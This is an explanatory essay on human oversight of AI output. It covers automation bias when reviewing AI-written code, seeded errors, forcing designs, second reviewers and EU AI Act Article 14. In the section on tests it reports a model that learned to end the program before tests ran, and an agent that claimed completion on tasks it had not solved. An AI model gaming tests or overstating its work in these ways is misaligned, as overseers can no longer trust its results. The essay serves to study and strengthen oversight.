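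One mistake can also produce many reversals. Meta wrongly added a cartoon to a bank of images that its software removes automatically. Users appealed 215 of the removals and won 98% of the time, but the software kept removing the cartoon because Meta left it in the bank until the case reached the Oversight Board, according to Popular Science's *Facebook’s automated image removal system is flawed, says Oversight Board*.

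A better measure would have experts re-examine a random sample of decisions, including those nobody appealed, without knowing what the software or the first reviewer had concluded. Deliberately planting errors could serve the same purpose. Meta told the Board in the wampum case that it regularly compared its hate speech decisions with those of expert reviewers. But it didn't report accuracy separately for posts that quote hate speech to condemn it, so a good average could have hidden repeated mistakes on posts like the artist's.

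## Code review: the reviewer has every line

In code review, a programmer reads a change to a program before it becomes part of the product. On GitHub, a site where programmers share code, the change arrives as a pull request, which shows every added and deleted line. The reviewer can comment on particular lines, ask for changes or approve the pull request, and someone can then merge it into the main program.

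In code review, sometimes an AI comments on code that a person wrote, and sometimes a person reviews code that an AI wrote. Either way, the reviewer has all the code and can run it to see what it does, which nobody can do with a scan or a photograph. But reading code can take as much effort as writing it, because the reviewer has to work out what the code should do and what it does in every case. According to the cost-benefit account, people skip checks that take this much effort.

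### When an AI comments first

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested AI review comments with 29 developers who had professional experience. They planted 48 problems, from duplicated code to logical bugs, in 12 small programs. The developers reviewed some programs from scratch, some starting from a review by ChatGPT (then running on GPT-4), and some starting from a review that listed every planted problem. The researchers had written the complete reviews themselves but told the developers they were automatic.

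| | No AI review | ChatGPT's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems reported (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted problems reported (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Time taken (average) | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |

With ChatGPT's review, developers reported more problems, but no more of the planted ones. The additional problems were mostly minor. Two outside developers, rating severity from 1 to 3, gave the planted problems an average of 2.2 and ChatGPT's additional ones 1.6. One serious bug that ChatGPT missed was in a function that converted numbers to base 8 instead of base 16.

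ChatGPT's reviews already listed 42% of the planted problems on average. If the developers had found half of the rest, as they did when working alone, they would have reported about 71%. They reported 50%, which suggests they found only about one in seven of the problems ChatGPT missed. This estimate is rough because it mixes an average with a median, and the problems ChatGPT missed may have been harder for people too.

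The location of the comments also suggests that developers who started from ChatGPT's review searched less for themselves. They commented on 371 different lines in total, mostly close to the ones ChatGPT had picked out, while developers working alone commented on 484. Radiologists' gaze similarly moved towards the places an AI had marked.

The developers dropped about one in nine of ChatGPT's points, so they didn't simply approve what they saw. They also saved no time, even when the review was complete and correct, because they had to understand each comment and check it against the code. The differences in time were not statistically significant. Checking the AI's comments seems to have made the developers look less for problems the comments missed.

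The experiment was small, with 24 reviews in each condition, and GPT-4 is far weaker than current models. A better AI reviewer would list more of the problems, which would improve the final reviews, but the experiment gives no reason to expect people to find the problems the AI missed. Tufano and colleagues recommend that developers read the code themselves before seeing the AI's comments. This order could also work when AI critics point out bugs to human raters.

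*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes an industrial study of 4,335 pull requests that also had mixed results. Developers acted on many AI comments but complained that some were wrong or irrelevant, and pull requests took longer to close on average.

### When an AI wrote the code

Early experiments on AI-written code studied people writing programs, not reviewing them. In a 2023 experiment by Perry and colleagues, 47 people did security-related programming tasks. Those with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more confident that it was secure, as Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) recount in *Plausible Is Not Enough*. Because of its age, the experiment is weak evidence of how secure AI-written code is now.

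The experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, in which people fixed 39% of the silent defects in an agent's code, is closer to a test of review. In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) tested a narrower decision on a much larger group. They asked 385 people to review a change and accept or reject a proposed revision to it, which was correct in some cases and incorrect in others. They also varied the code's complexity and whether a label attributed the revision to a person or an AI.

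People accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was complex, even though they could read every line of both simple and complex code. Complex code takes more work to check and its errors are harder to recognise, and the result doesn't show which of these mattered. The label saying who wrote the code made no detectable difference. People may therefore accept bad code because it is hard to read, rather than because they trust machines too much.

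A label can still affect where people look. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners from 20 organisations while they reviewed four short Python files with planted faults. The researchers labelled some passages as AI-generated, although people had written all the code. Each passage had the label for only some participants, so differences in the code can't explain the results.

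Participants looked at labelled passages for longer. On one 25-line passage, the label added about 15 seconds, or 60%. However, their eyes jumped the same distance between fixations with and without the label. Short jumps suggest line-by-line reading and long ones suggest skimming, so Khojah and colleagues conclude that participants spent more time on the labelled code without reading it more thoroughly. But many participants had said they reviewed it more thoroughly.

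That conclusion may be too harsh, because someone who reads a passage twice at the same pace has still examined it more. The labels also displayed the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 participants used it in their reviews. Some of them went back and forth to see whether the code did what the prompt asked, which is a good way to verify code. The researchers didn't measure how many faults people found, so it isn't clear whether the extra time helped.

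Earlier gaze studies suggest that it could. Khojah and colleagues cite one in which people who looked longer at buggy code found more bugs. In another, reviewers who believed that a machine had written a change looked less at the code and more at its tests. Rahman and colleagues cite a laboratory study of 28 people by Tang and colleagues, in which knowing that an AI had written the code increased some kinds of checking and improved some measures of performance.

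### Records of AI agents' pull requests

GitHub's public records cover far more decisions than any experiment. They show who commented on a pull request, who approved it and when, but not what anyone read or which changes contained errors.

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests written by AI agents. They found that 61% received no review, and that only AI reviewed 59% of the rest. Their counts imply that a person reviewed about 16% of all the pull requests. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (2026) found reviewer feedback on 22% of the same pull requests, so the exact figure depends on what counts as a review.

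Many pull requests written by people also get no human review. In projects with both AI-written and human-written pull requests, the counts from Duma and colleagues imply that a person took part in reviewing 30% of the AI-written ones and 31% of the human-written ones. But about 26% of people's comments on AI-written code were instructions to an AI, such as telling it to fix something, compared with under 2% on human-written code.

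Unreviewed merges also became less common. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026), the share of merged AI-written pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to nearly the rate for human-written ones, about 14%, by early 2026.

But the person who reviewed an AI-written change was often the one who had asked for it. In 40.1% of cases, nobody else examined it; the comparable figure for human-written pull requests was 21.5%. Whether AI-written code gets more or less independent review than human-written code depends on whether researchers count this person as an independent reviewer. Either choice is defensible, because the person didn't write the code and so may look at it with fresh eyes, but they also want the feature they asked for.

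People merge some AI agents' code changes much more often than others'. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) found that developers merged 65.0% of agents' bug fixes overall, 81.6% of those by OpenAI's Codex, and 42.4% of those by GitHub's Copilot. In *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026), Codex's pull requests averaged 0.05 comments from people, and Copilot's averaged 1.31.

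People merged Codex's fixes most readily and said least about its pull requests. Codex may have written better code, or its reviewers may have looked less closely. Developers may also have checked its work before they opened the pull request, in which case the record would not show that review. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) notes more generally that approval and merge rates give little insight into how people reached their decisions.

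Studies disagree even about whether AI-written code gets more discussion than human-written code. Agarwal and colleagues found that it gets less and that developers merge it several times faster. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) also found faster merging, but four of the five agents it studied received more comments on average than people did. Its overall differences in merge speed and number of comments were both negligible.

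### Do reviewers become less careful?

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for signs that reviewers relax as they get used to AI-written code. They followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests during 2025. The overall share of reviews that ended in approval rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth.

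Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so the reviewers don't seem to have become more lenient in general. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), a follow-up study, found that the effect of experience remained after accounting for the date and the size of the pull request.

Yu and colleagues think habituation is the best explanation. They argue that reviewers who had good reason to trust the agents would approve more often but keep commenting as much. That argument is weak because many comments point out problems, so better code would lead to fewer comments as well as more approvals. All the agents received updates during 2025, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure code quality. The median time from opening a pull request to reviewing it also rose, from 3.9 hours to 13.5, but this probably reflects a longer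 queue more than slower reading.

Comments are a poor measure of attention because a reviewer can read a change closely and have nothing to say. When people did comment on a line of AI-written code, the median comment was 11 words long and about a quarter were five words or fewer, according to *Beyond Lexical Metrics*.

Another possible measure is how often teams later revert merged code. But *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) did not use reverts as a main outcome, because teams also revert code when they redesign a program. Reverts would also miss many errors, because teams don't revert code over bugs they haven't noticed.

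### What developers say they check

Developers say they are much stricter with AI-written code. Rahman and colleagues at the University of Saskatchewan, who don't work for a company that sells coding tools, surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries. They asked each person the same questions about pull requests written by people and by AI.

| | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high initial trust in the code | 52.7% | 15.5% |
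| Thinking through critical cases themselves is what most often satisfies them | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Would block approval if they couldn't resolve an uncertainty in time | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Would pause the review if it was unclear who was responsible for the code | 14.6% | 29.3% |

Respondents also said they gave higher priority to inspecting the tests and running AI-written code on their own machines. If they do all this, they are treating the code as evidence they have to examine.

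The behavioural evidence is less reassuring. Singh and colleagues found no detectable effect of an AI label on whether people accepted incorrect revisions. In the GitHub records that Yu and colleagues studied, reviewers were by June 2025 approving AI-written pull requests about ten percentage points more often than human-written ones. This is hard to reconcile with a survey in which more than twice as many people said they would block an uncertain AI-written change as said they would block a human-written one.

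Both could still be accurate. The survey is more recent, its respondents were volunteers, and reviewers may approve more AI-written changes because those changes are simpler. But asking about people and AI side by side encourages respondents to report a difference, and some may have described how they think they should review. Another survey, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), acknowledges that its questions may have influenced the answers by mentioning low-effort AI contributions and stricter review criteria.

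People's accounts of how they review code can be wrong in either direction. In the eye-tracking experiment, 20 of the 32 participants said they treated labelled and unlabelled code the same, but even they tended to give the labelled passages some extra attention.

### Tests as a substitute for reading

A test runs the code on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected answer, so a reviewer can check the code without reading it. A test takes seconds, can be repeated without tiring the reviewer, and can help even a reviewer who couldn't follow the code. One participant in the eye-tracking experiment said they would glance at AI-written code for anything "absolutely stupid" and otherwise rely on the tests.

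But a test can only compare the code with the expected answer that someone wrote down. If the same AI wrote both the code and the test, both may contain the same mistake. Suppose a shop's specification says: "Delivery costs £5. It is free if the customer spends £50 or more after discounts." An AI writes this function:

```
def total(price, discount):
    delivery = 0 if price >= 50 else 5
    return price - discount + delivery
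```

It also writes four tests, and the function passes them all:

| Price | Discount | Expected answer in the AI's test | Function's answer | Correct answer under the specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £60 | £0 | £60 | £60 | £60 |
| £40 | £0 | £45 | £45 | £45 |
| £80 | £10 | £70 | £70 | £70 |
| £55 | £10 | £45 | £45 | £50 |

The function decides whether delivery is free before it subtracts the discount. In the last row, the customer spends only £45 and should pay for delivery. The test covers this case, but the AI worked out the expected answer from the same misreading of the specification. A reviewer who read only the code would find it tidy and plausible, and a tool that measures how much of the code the tests run would report 100%. To see the error, a reviewer has to compare the code or the tests with the words "after discounts". The raw evidence for "this code is correct" therefore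 includes the specification as well as the code.

Tests also change which errors are left for the reviewer. Suppose an AI writes 100 functions, of which 80 are correct, 15 contain slips such as a wrong variable, and five are based on a misreading of the specification. If its tests catch 14 of the slips and none of the misreadings, 86 functions pass, and 93% of those are correct, up from 80%. But five of the six remaining errors are misreadings, and a reviewer who trusts the tests will miss all of them.

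An AI's own judgment that it has finished a task is much weaker evidence than an independent test. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) reports an evaluation of four models on 50 tasks. One model submitted work in every trial but solved the task in only 44% of them, according to an external check.

Correct tests can also miss errors they weren't written to check for. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) cites a study of more than 20,000 software issues in which an older model, Llama 3.3, introduced about nine times as many new security weaknesses as human developers. Tests of whether the program worked were unlikely to catch these weaknesses, because a program can give every customer the right total and still let an attacker read the database. The paper also describes a model that was supposed to make tests pass but learned during training to end the program before the tests ran. A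 reviewer who relies on tests therefore needs to know that they ran.

Tests are more useful when someone writes the expected answers from the specification without seeing the AI's code. That person could misread the specification too, but is less likely to misread it the same way the AI did. Reviewers who don't have time for this can at least read the AI's tests. In the shop example, asking whether a £55 order with £10 off should cost £45 is easier than tracing the function, and it exposes the same mistake.

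### Less time for each line

The developers in the experiment by Tufano and colleagues worked slowly. The programs averaged about 250 lines, and reviews without AI took 42 minutes on average, or roughly ten seconds per line. At that pace, they still found only half of the planted problems.

*Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) cites estimates that developers spent 3.2 hours a week on code review at Google and 6.4 hours in open-source projects. At ten seconds per line, a reviewer can read about 1,150 lines in 3.2 hours. If AI agents produced five times as much code and review time stayed the same, reviewers would have to read each line in two seconds or leave four fifths of the code unread.

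The fivefold figure is invented, but the growth is real. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) identified 2.83 million pull requests written by AI agents. The number reviewed by another AI or by the same product rose from fewer than 100 in the first quarter of 2025 to roughly 80,000 in the third.

Agarwal and colleagues found a fall in unreviewed merges, which suggests that more AI-written changes were getting at least some human attention by early 2026. But these records don't show how long anyone spent on each line, so reviews may have become shorter. The eye-tracking results suggest that AI-written code may also need more time, since the label added most to reading time on the more complex passages.

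One response is to have AI review the code that AI writes. This adds reviewing capacity, but the review isn't necessarily independent. Of the 248,641 AI-written pull requests that received an AI review, 208,145 got one from the product that wrote the code. A reviewer built on the same model could misread "after discounts" in the same way as the AI that wrote the function and its tests.

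## Experiments and rules that try to make people check

Besides giving reviewers the raw evidence, organisations can hide the AI's scores, plant errors, warn and train reviewers, add a second reviewer, or have reviewers record a judgment before they see the AI's. These measures affect different steps, from opening the evidence to acting on it.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Reviewers who must record their own answer before seeing the AI's have to examine the evidence without being influenced by the AI. If the two answers differ, the reviewers know that at least one is wrong.

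*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested ways to make people check an AI's suggestions. In the experiment, 199 people looked at photos of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI made suggestions, but it was wrong on a quarter of the meals because it had overlooked the main source of carbohydrate, which was in the photo. Some people saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others used one of three "cognitive forcing" designs: they answered first and could then revise, they had to click to see the suggestion, or they waited 30 seconds for it.

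| What people had | Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | Right ingredient overall |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 42% |
| Suggestion and explanation immediately | 8% | 56% |
| A forcing design | 27% | 57% |

Forcing more than tripled people's accuracy on meals the AI got wrong, but people with no AI still did much better on the same meals. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the result isn't specific to judging first. The figures imply that forcing also lowered accuracy when the AI was right, from about 72% to 67%. This fits Vasconcelos and colleagues' description of forcing as reducing reliance on good advice as well as bad.

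Buçinca said in Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* that participants disliked the forcing designs, but their ratings are less clear. They found these designs significantly more complex but were only slightly less willing to use them often (3.62 out of 5, compared with 3.78), a difference that could be due to chance. People who trusted and liked a system more also tended to do worse when it was wrong. An organisation that chooses the display its reviewers like best may therefore make them worse at catching errors.

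Professionals showed a smaller effect. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) gave 19 veterinary radiologists 40 X-rays of dogs and asked which of 33 possible findings each showed. Eleven saw the AI's output from the start, and eight recorded their own findings before seeing it. When the AI flagged a finding, those who saw its output from the start reported the finding 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who judged first. On findings that experts usually agree about, those who judged first were more accurate when the AI was wrong (66% compared with 62%) and less accurate when it was right (94% compared with 96%). With so few radiologists, these differences are uncertain.

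For findings that needed urgent care, the order made almost no difference (67% and 65%). The radiologists may already have been examining those carefully, as the cost-benefit account predicts. Judging first took no longer, with a median of 139 seconds per X-ray compared with 152.

But once the radiologists had made their own judgments, they changed only 5% of the findings on which they disagreed with the AI, although it was more accurate than they were. Judging first made them examine the images for themselves, but it didn't make them reconsider their mistakes.

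Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, randomly assigned 240 trainee teachers to judge classroom scenarios before seeing AI advice, after seeing it, or without it. They chose a teaching plan and the reason for it, and an expert panel had decided which answers were correct. When the advice was misleading, trainees who judged first were right 53.5% of the time, compared with 37.3% for those who saw the advice first. When the advice was good, those who judged first were right 65.2% of the time and those who saw it first 66.2%, a difference that could be chance.

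When the advice was misleading, the trainees who judged before seeing it did about as well as those with no AI. That is a better result than Buçinca and colleagues found, perhaps because each of the trainees' scenarios was a short text that contained all the evidence. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) had members of the public judge defendants from witness statements, and also found that wrong advice did more harm when it came before people's own judgment (*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*).

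Judging first helps less when the AI rarely makes mistakes. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 doctors difficult cases and planted no errors in the AI's answers. Doctors who consulted the AI first scored 85% and those who consulted it second scored 82%, but the difference was not significant. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who consulted the AI first scored 8.9 percentage points higher.

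Forcing designs can also fail. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people on predicting violence by psychiatric patients, in which three forcing designs did not reduce the bias from AI recommendations. They were least effective for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who may most need a push to check.

### Hiding scores and examining the trace first

A related remedy in forensic science is to control what an examiner knows while looking at the evidence. Stewart and Kukucka recount an experiment in which fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their earlier judgments of the same prints after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi.

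A suspect's fingerprint can have a similar effect. In 2004 a computer search led the FBI to link an Oregon lawyer, Brandon Mayfield, to a print from the Madrid train bombings. The US Justice Department's inspector general found in *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006) that examiners had noticed some real similarities and then, influenced by Mayfield's print, begun to see features in the blurred Madrid print that were not there. Spanish police later matched the Madrid print to another man.

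Many forensic scientists therefore recommend examining the trace, meaning the print or other material from the crime scene, before seeing the suspect's sample. The examiner marks and records the trace's features before comparing it with the sample. If they later add a feature, the record shows that they added it after seeing the sample. This helps with examining and recognising, because the examiner can't search the trace for features of a sample they haven't seen.

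An officer using facial recognition could do the same by describing the person in the surveillance image before opening the list of candidates. In Porcha Woodruff's case, a note that the woman in the video had no visible tattoo and was not pregnant would have given officers something to test the match against.

Stewart and Kukucka also suggest hiding the software's similarity scores and shuffling the candidates. The evidence for this is indirect, because the experiments with secretly shuffled fingerprint lists and random similarity scores didn't test whether people make fewer false matches when they see no scores and know the order is random.

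Shuffling also discards useful information. The Detroit search returned 73 candidates. If a list that long were shuffled and included the culprit, an examiner would need 37 comparisons on average to reach them. With a good ranking, it might take one or two. Stewart and Kukucka describe a compromise, which is to reveal the scores after the examiner has recorded a decision and document any change. The examiner first sees the evidence without the AI's verdict, as in an evidence-only display, but gets the verdict afterwards.

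### Seeded errors

For more than two decades, airports have used software called threat image projection, which adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. Screeners who report the item see a message that it was artificial, and those who clear the bag see a message that they missed it.

The system measures detection, because the software records where every planted threat is. It may also sustain detection, because screeners see threats more often than they otherwise would. Wolfe and colleagues found in *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007) that several attempts to stop people missing rare targets failed. But after short bursts of practice with common targets and immediate feedback, people kept finding targets when they became rare again.

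Seeded errors can also change whether a check is worth the reviewer's time. In the earlier example, a five-minute check saved the reviewer only 0.36 minutes on average. If another 2% of items were seeded errors, and the reviewer caught 60% of those in the items they checked, the check would save more time than it took once each missed seeded error used up about 390 minutes (six and a half hours) of the reviewer's time, perhaps in retraining. Catching seeded errors would then add roughly 4.7 minutes (0.02 × 0.6 × 390) to the average saving. Just telling reviewers they missed one may be too mild, though professional pride could make up some of the difference.

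Measuring the catch rate takes more seeded errors than people might expect. If reviewers catch a share r of n seeded errors, the 95% margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √(r × (1 − r) / n)

If reviewers catch 30 of 50 seeded errors, r is 0.6 and the margin is 1.96 × √(0.24 / 50), or about 0.14, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 74%. The next table shows how this range narrows as the number of seeded errors grows, and how long one reviewer would take to see that many at the Snapchat moderators' pace of 200 posts an hour, if 1% of the posts were seeded.

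| Seeded errors | Plausible range if reviewers catch 60% | Hours of reviewing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 46% to 74% | 25 |
| 100 | 50% to 70% | 50 |
| 369 | 55% to 65% | 185 |
| 1,000 | 57% to 63% | 500 |

To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 60% to 70% in the share of errors caught, an organisation would need about 350 seeded errors before the change and 350 after it. A team can collect these in a few days, but someone who reviews 20 long reports a week can't. Even a reviewer who catches all 50 seeded errors in a test could still be missing up to about 6% of such errors.

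These ranges account only for chance, not for whether the seeded errors resemble the AI's real ones. If an organisation plants wrong dates and the AI's worst mistakes are misread contracts, a high catch rate will be misleading. The 50 cancers that Evans and colleagues added to a clinic's normal caseload are a good model, because they were real cancers on real mammograms. A missed error also doesn't show whether reviewers failed to open the evidence, overlooked the important part, or saw the problem and let it pass.

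Facial recognition has no such test in ordinary use. Every candidate on the list is a possible suspect, so an officer who picks the wrong one gets no warning. Stewart and Kukucka suggest adding faces of people who can't be guilty, such as lookalikes who died before the crime. Choosing one of these faces would be a known error, and a department could use those errors to estimate how often its officers accuse innocent people.

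The main drawback is the time reviewers spend on seeded errors. The organisation must also remove each one before anyone acts on it, so that, for example, doctors don't treat a patient for a planted tumour.

### Warnings, training and accountability

Warnings are cheap, and they can help a little. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, asked 175 students to classify images of cells by whether dark or light ones were more common. An AI gave a recommendation with each image and was wrong on ten of the 60, all of them with 40% dark cells. On those ten images:

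- Students who had read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong made errors 13% of the time.
- Students who had read that 80% were correct made errors 20% of the time.
- Students who had read nothing about its accuracy made errors 29% of the time.

Only the gap between 13% and 29% was statistically significant, and only for the last five of the ten images. On equally difficult images where the AI was right, all three groups made errors 5% to 7% of the time. So even the students with the most effective warning did worse when the AI misled them. In a third experiment, people who had an AI and a warning still made more errors than people working alone.

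The students who had read nothing later estimated that the AI was wrong 22% of the time, closer to the true 17% than the other groups' estimates. They also followed its wrong advice most often, so students can't have followed wrong advice only because they overestimated the AI's accuracy.

A warning may work better if it tells reviewers which cases to check. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this with 72 doctors in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. The doctors could consult ChatGPT's recommendations on six cases, and three recommendations contained serious planted errors. Half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a red, amber or green light for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other AI models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others.

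That is a useful gain, but the summary result combines right and wrong recommendations, so the lights may have reassured doctors about good advice as well as alerting them to bad advice. The lights were also AI output, so a doctor who follows them without reading the case is trusting three other AIs instead of the first, and will miss any error that all of them miss.

General training in AI doesn't fully protect people from following flawed recommendations. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial with 44 doctors who, according to NEJM Clinician, had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9%, and those who received flawed ones scored 73.3%. Every doctor had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether it helped. Practice with real failures had larger effects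 in the space-capsule experiments, but only on the type of failure the students had encountered.

Holding reviewers accountable could make them bear more of the loss from an error. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people in a simulated flight task made fewer automation-related errors when they had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance. But in *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues reported that imposing accountability on professional pilots had no effect. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but that may be because conscientious people tend both to feel accountable and to check carefully.

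The pilots' result suggests that extra accountability adds little when people already take responsibility for their work. Similarly, *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), a review of research on AI explanations, found much weaker automation bias, or none, in studies where experts did tasks from their own jobs. It suggests that paid volunteers in other studies had little reason to check. But motivation isn't sufficient. Experienced radiologists were wrong on over half of the mammograms with incorrect suggestions, and bonuses did not reduce over-reliance among the fact-checkers at Google DeepMind.

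Accountability can also be counterproductive if reviewers have to justify only their disagreements with the AI. The Polish advisers whose managers discouraged overrides had a good reason to agree. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when correcting took extra effort. An interface that lets reviewers accept an answer with one click but requires a paragraph to reject it therefore discourages them from acting on the mistakes they find. Requiring a reason in both cases would remove the imbalance but take more time on every item.

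### A second reviewer

If one reviewer misses 40% of the AI's errors, adding a second, equally good reviewer who works independently should reduce the share that gets through to 16% (0.4 × 0.4). The share will be higher if both reviewers tend to miss the same errors.

Suppose half of the AI's errors come with a convincing answer, and each reviewer misses 70% of those. The other half are obvious, and each reviewer misses 10%. Each reviewer still misses 40% of errors overall, but both miss 49% of the convincing errors and 1% of the obvious ones, so 25% of all errors get through. This can happen even if the reviewers never talk to each other, because both see the same persuasive answer. If the second reviewer simply follows the first, 40% get through and the second review catches no additional errors.

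In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues used a flight simulation to compare two-person crews with people working alone. The crews were just as likely to follow wrong automated advice and to overlook problems that the automation didn't report. Training about automation bias made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but no better at noticing unreported problems. The crew members worked together, so the experiment doesn't show what two separate reviews would achieve.

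Telling the second reviewer what a colleague concluded may be as harmful as showing them the AI's answer. In the Mayfield case, two more FBI examiners confirmed a colleague's match, and a court-appointed expert agreed. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* found that radiologists had about twice the odds of reaching the correct final decision when a wrong first opinion came from an AI as when it came from a person. They may have been more willing to contradict software than a colleague. Final accuracy was still lower when the AI went first (80.8% compared with 85.0%), because the AI raised more false alarms.

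Stewart and Kukucka recommend blind verification, in which a second qualified person makes the comparison without knowing the first person's decision. To make the reviews as independent as possible, an organisation would also have to hide the AI's answer from at least one reviewer. Some shared errors would remain, because a blurred photograph is hard for everyone to compare.

An AI is not automatically an independent second reviewer. Everett and colleagues told an AI to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answers, but the answers were in the same message. The transcripts suggested that the answers influenced it anyway. Sending the AI only the case would have prevented this.

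### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include many of those used in hiring, policing and decisions about public benefits. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article also explicitly requires that they be able to "remain aware" of automation bias.

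This rule covers more of the problem than access to evidence does, because it includes the ability to reject an answer. But being aware of automation bias is a modest goal, since the AI still misled the students who had read that it was wrong 20% of the time. Vicente and Matute point out that current laws don't define adequate supervision or specify how to ensure it. A company could give overseers a warning and an override button without measuring how many errors they catch.

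Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, which includes searching for an unknown person's face in a database. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The experiment by Howard and colleagues gives an idea of how much this could help. At the rates they found, agreement from one reviewer who has seen the software's verdict raises the chance that a candidate is the right person from 50% to 74%, while agreement from two fully independent reviewers would raise it to 89%.

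The true improvement would be smaller, because a close lookalike is likely to fool both reviewers. The word "separately" suggests that they shouldn't decide together, but the article doesn't require hiding the software's score or the first reviewer's decision. It also doesn't require evidence besides the faces, whereas Detroit agreed to collect such evidence. Two careful reviewers could have confirmed that Jason Vernau was the man in the bank video without discovering that he had cashed a different cheque.

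The two-person rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is deemed disproportionate under EU or national law. A country could therefore exempt police, whose mistakes can put innocent people in jail.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect for most high-risk uses in August 2026, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety laws. Until then, there will be no record of how well Article 14 works.

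### Can a duty to oversee make things worse?

Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies and argued that such rules can do harm. He argued that people mostly can't do what the policies ask of them, such as spotting an algorithm's mistakes, yet the policies make it easier for governments to adopt flawed or controversial systems, because officials can answer objections by saying that a person makes the final decision. He added that when something goes wrong, the blame falls on that person and not on the agency that chose the system or the company that sold it.

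RisCanvi, a Spanish system that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend, shows why this is plausible. Officials can confirm or change each assessment, but Agudo and colleagues report that officials disagree with the system only 3.2% of the time, although only about 18% of the prisoners it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend. An 18% risk could still be high compared with other prisoners, so this doesn't mean that 82% of the high-risk ratings are wrong. The officials' approval makes the system look supervised but changes few of its assessments.

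The FDA also has an exemption under which it checks some medical software less, because a clinician might check the software's recommendations.

Green proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its planned oversight works. The public would then review and approve the plan before the agency adopted the system.

One reply is that the first part of the argument is too general. Most of the students in the second space-capsule experiment avoided the wrong diagnosis, and wrong explanations didn't reduce the accuracy of Snapchat's moderators, so people can oversee some systems under some conditions. This weakens the claim that oversight doesn't work, but supports Green's demand that agencies show that oversight works in their own case.

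Defenders of the AI Act can also reply that Article 14 isn't a substitute for making systems safe. The Act separately requires high-risk systems to meet standards for accuracy, data quality and risk management, so a company can't excuse a bad system by adding a reviewer. The strength of this reply will depend on enforcement. If regulators test the accuracy of systems but only read a description of the oversight, companies could still promise human checks that rarely catch errors.

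Johann Laux, in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), accepts that overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives. He would keep them, but design institutions without assuming that they will do their work well. These institutions could require overseers to justify their decisions, have several people decide together, and let others challenge the result. Laux's position partly overlaps with Green's, since both want someone to oversee the overseers.

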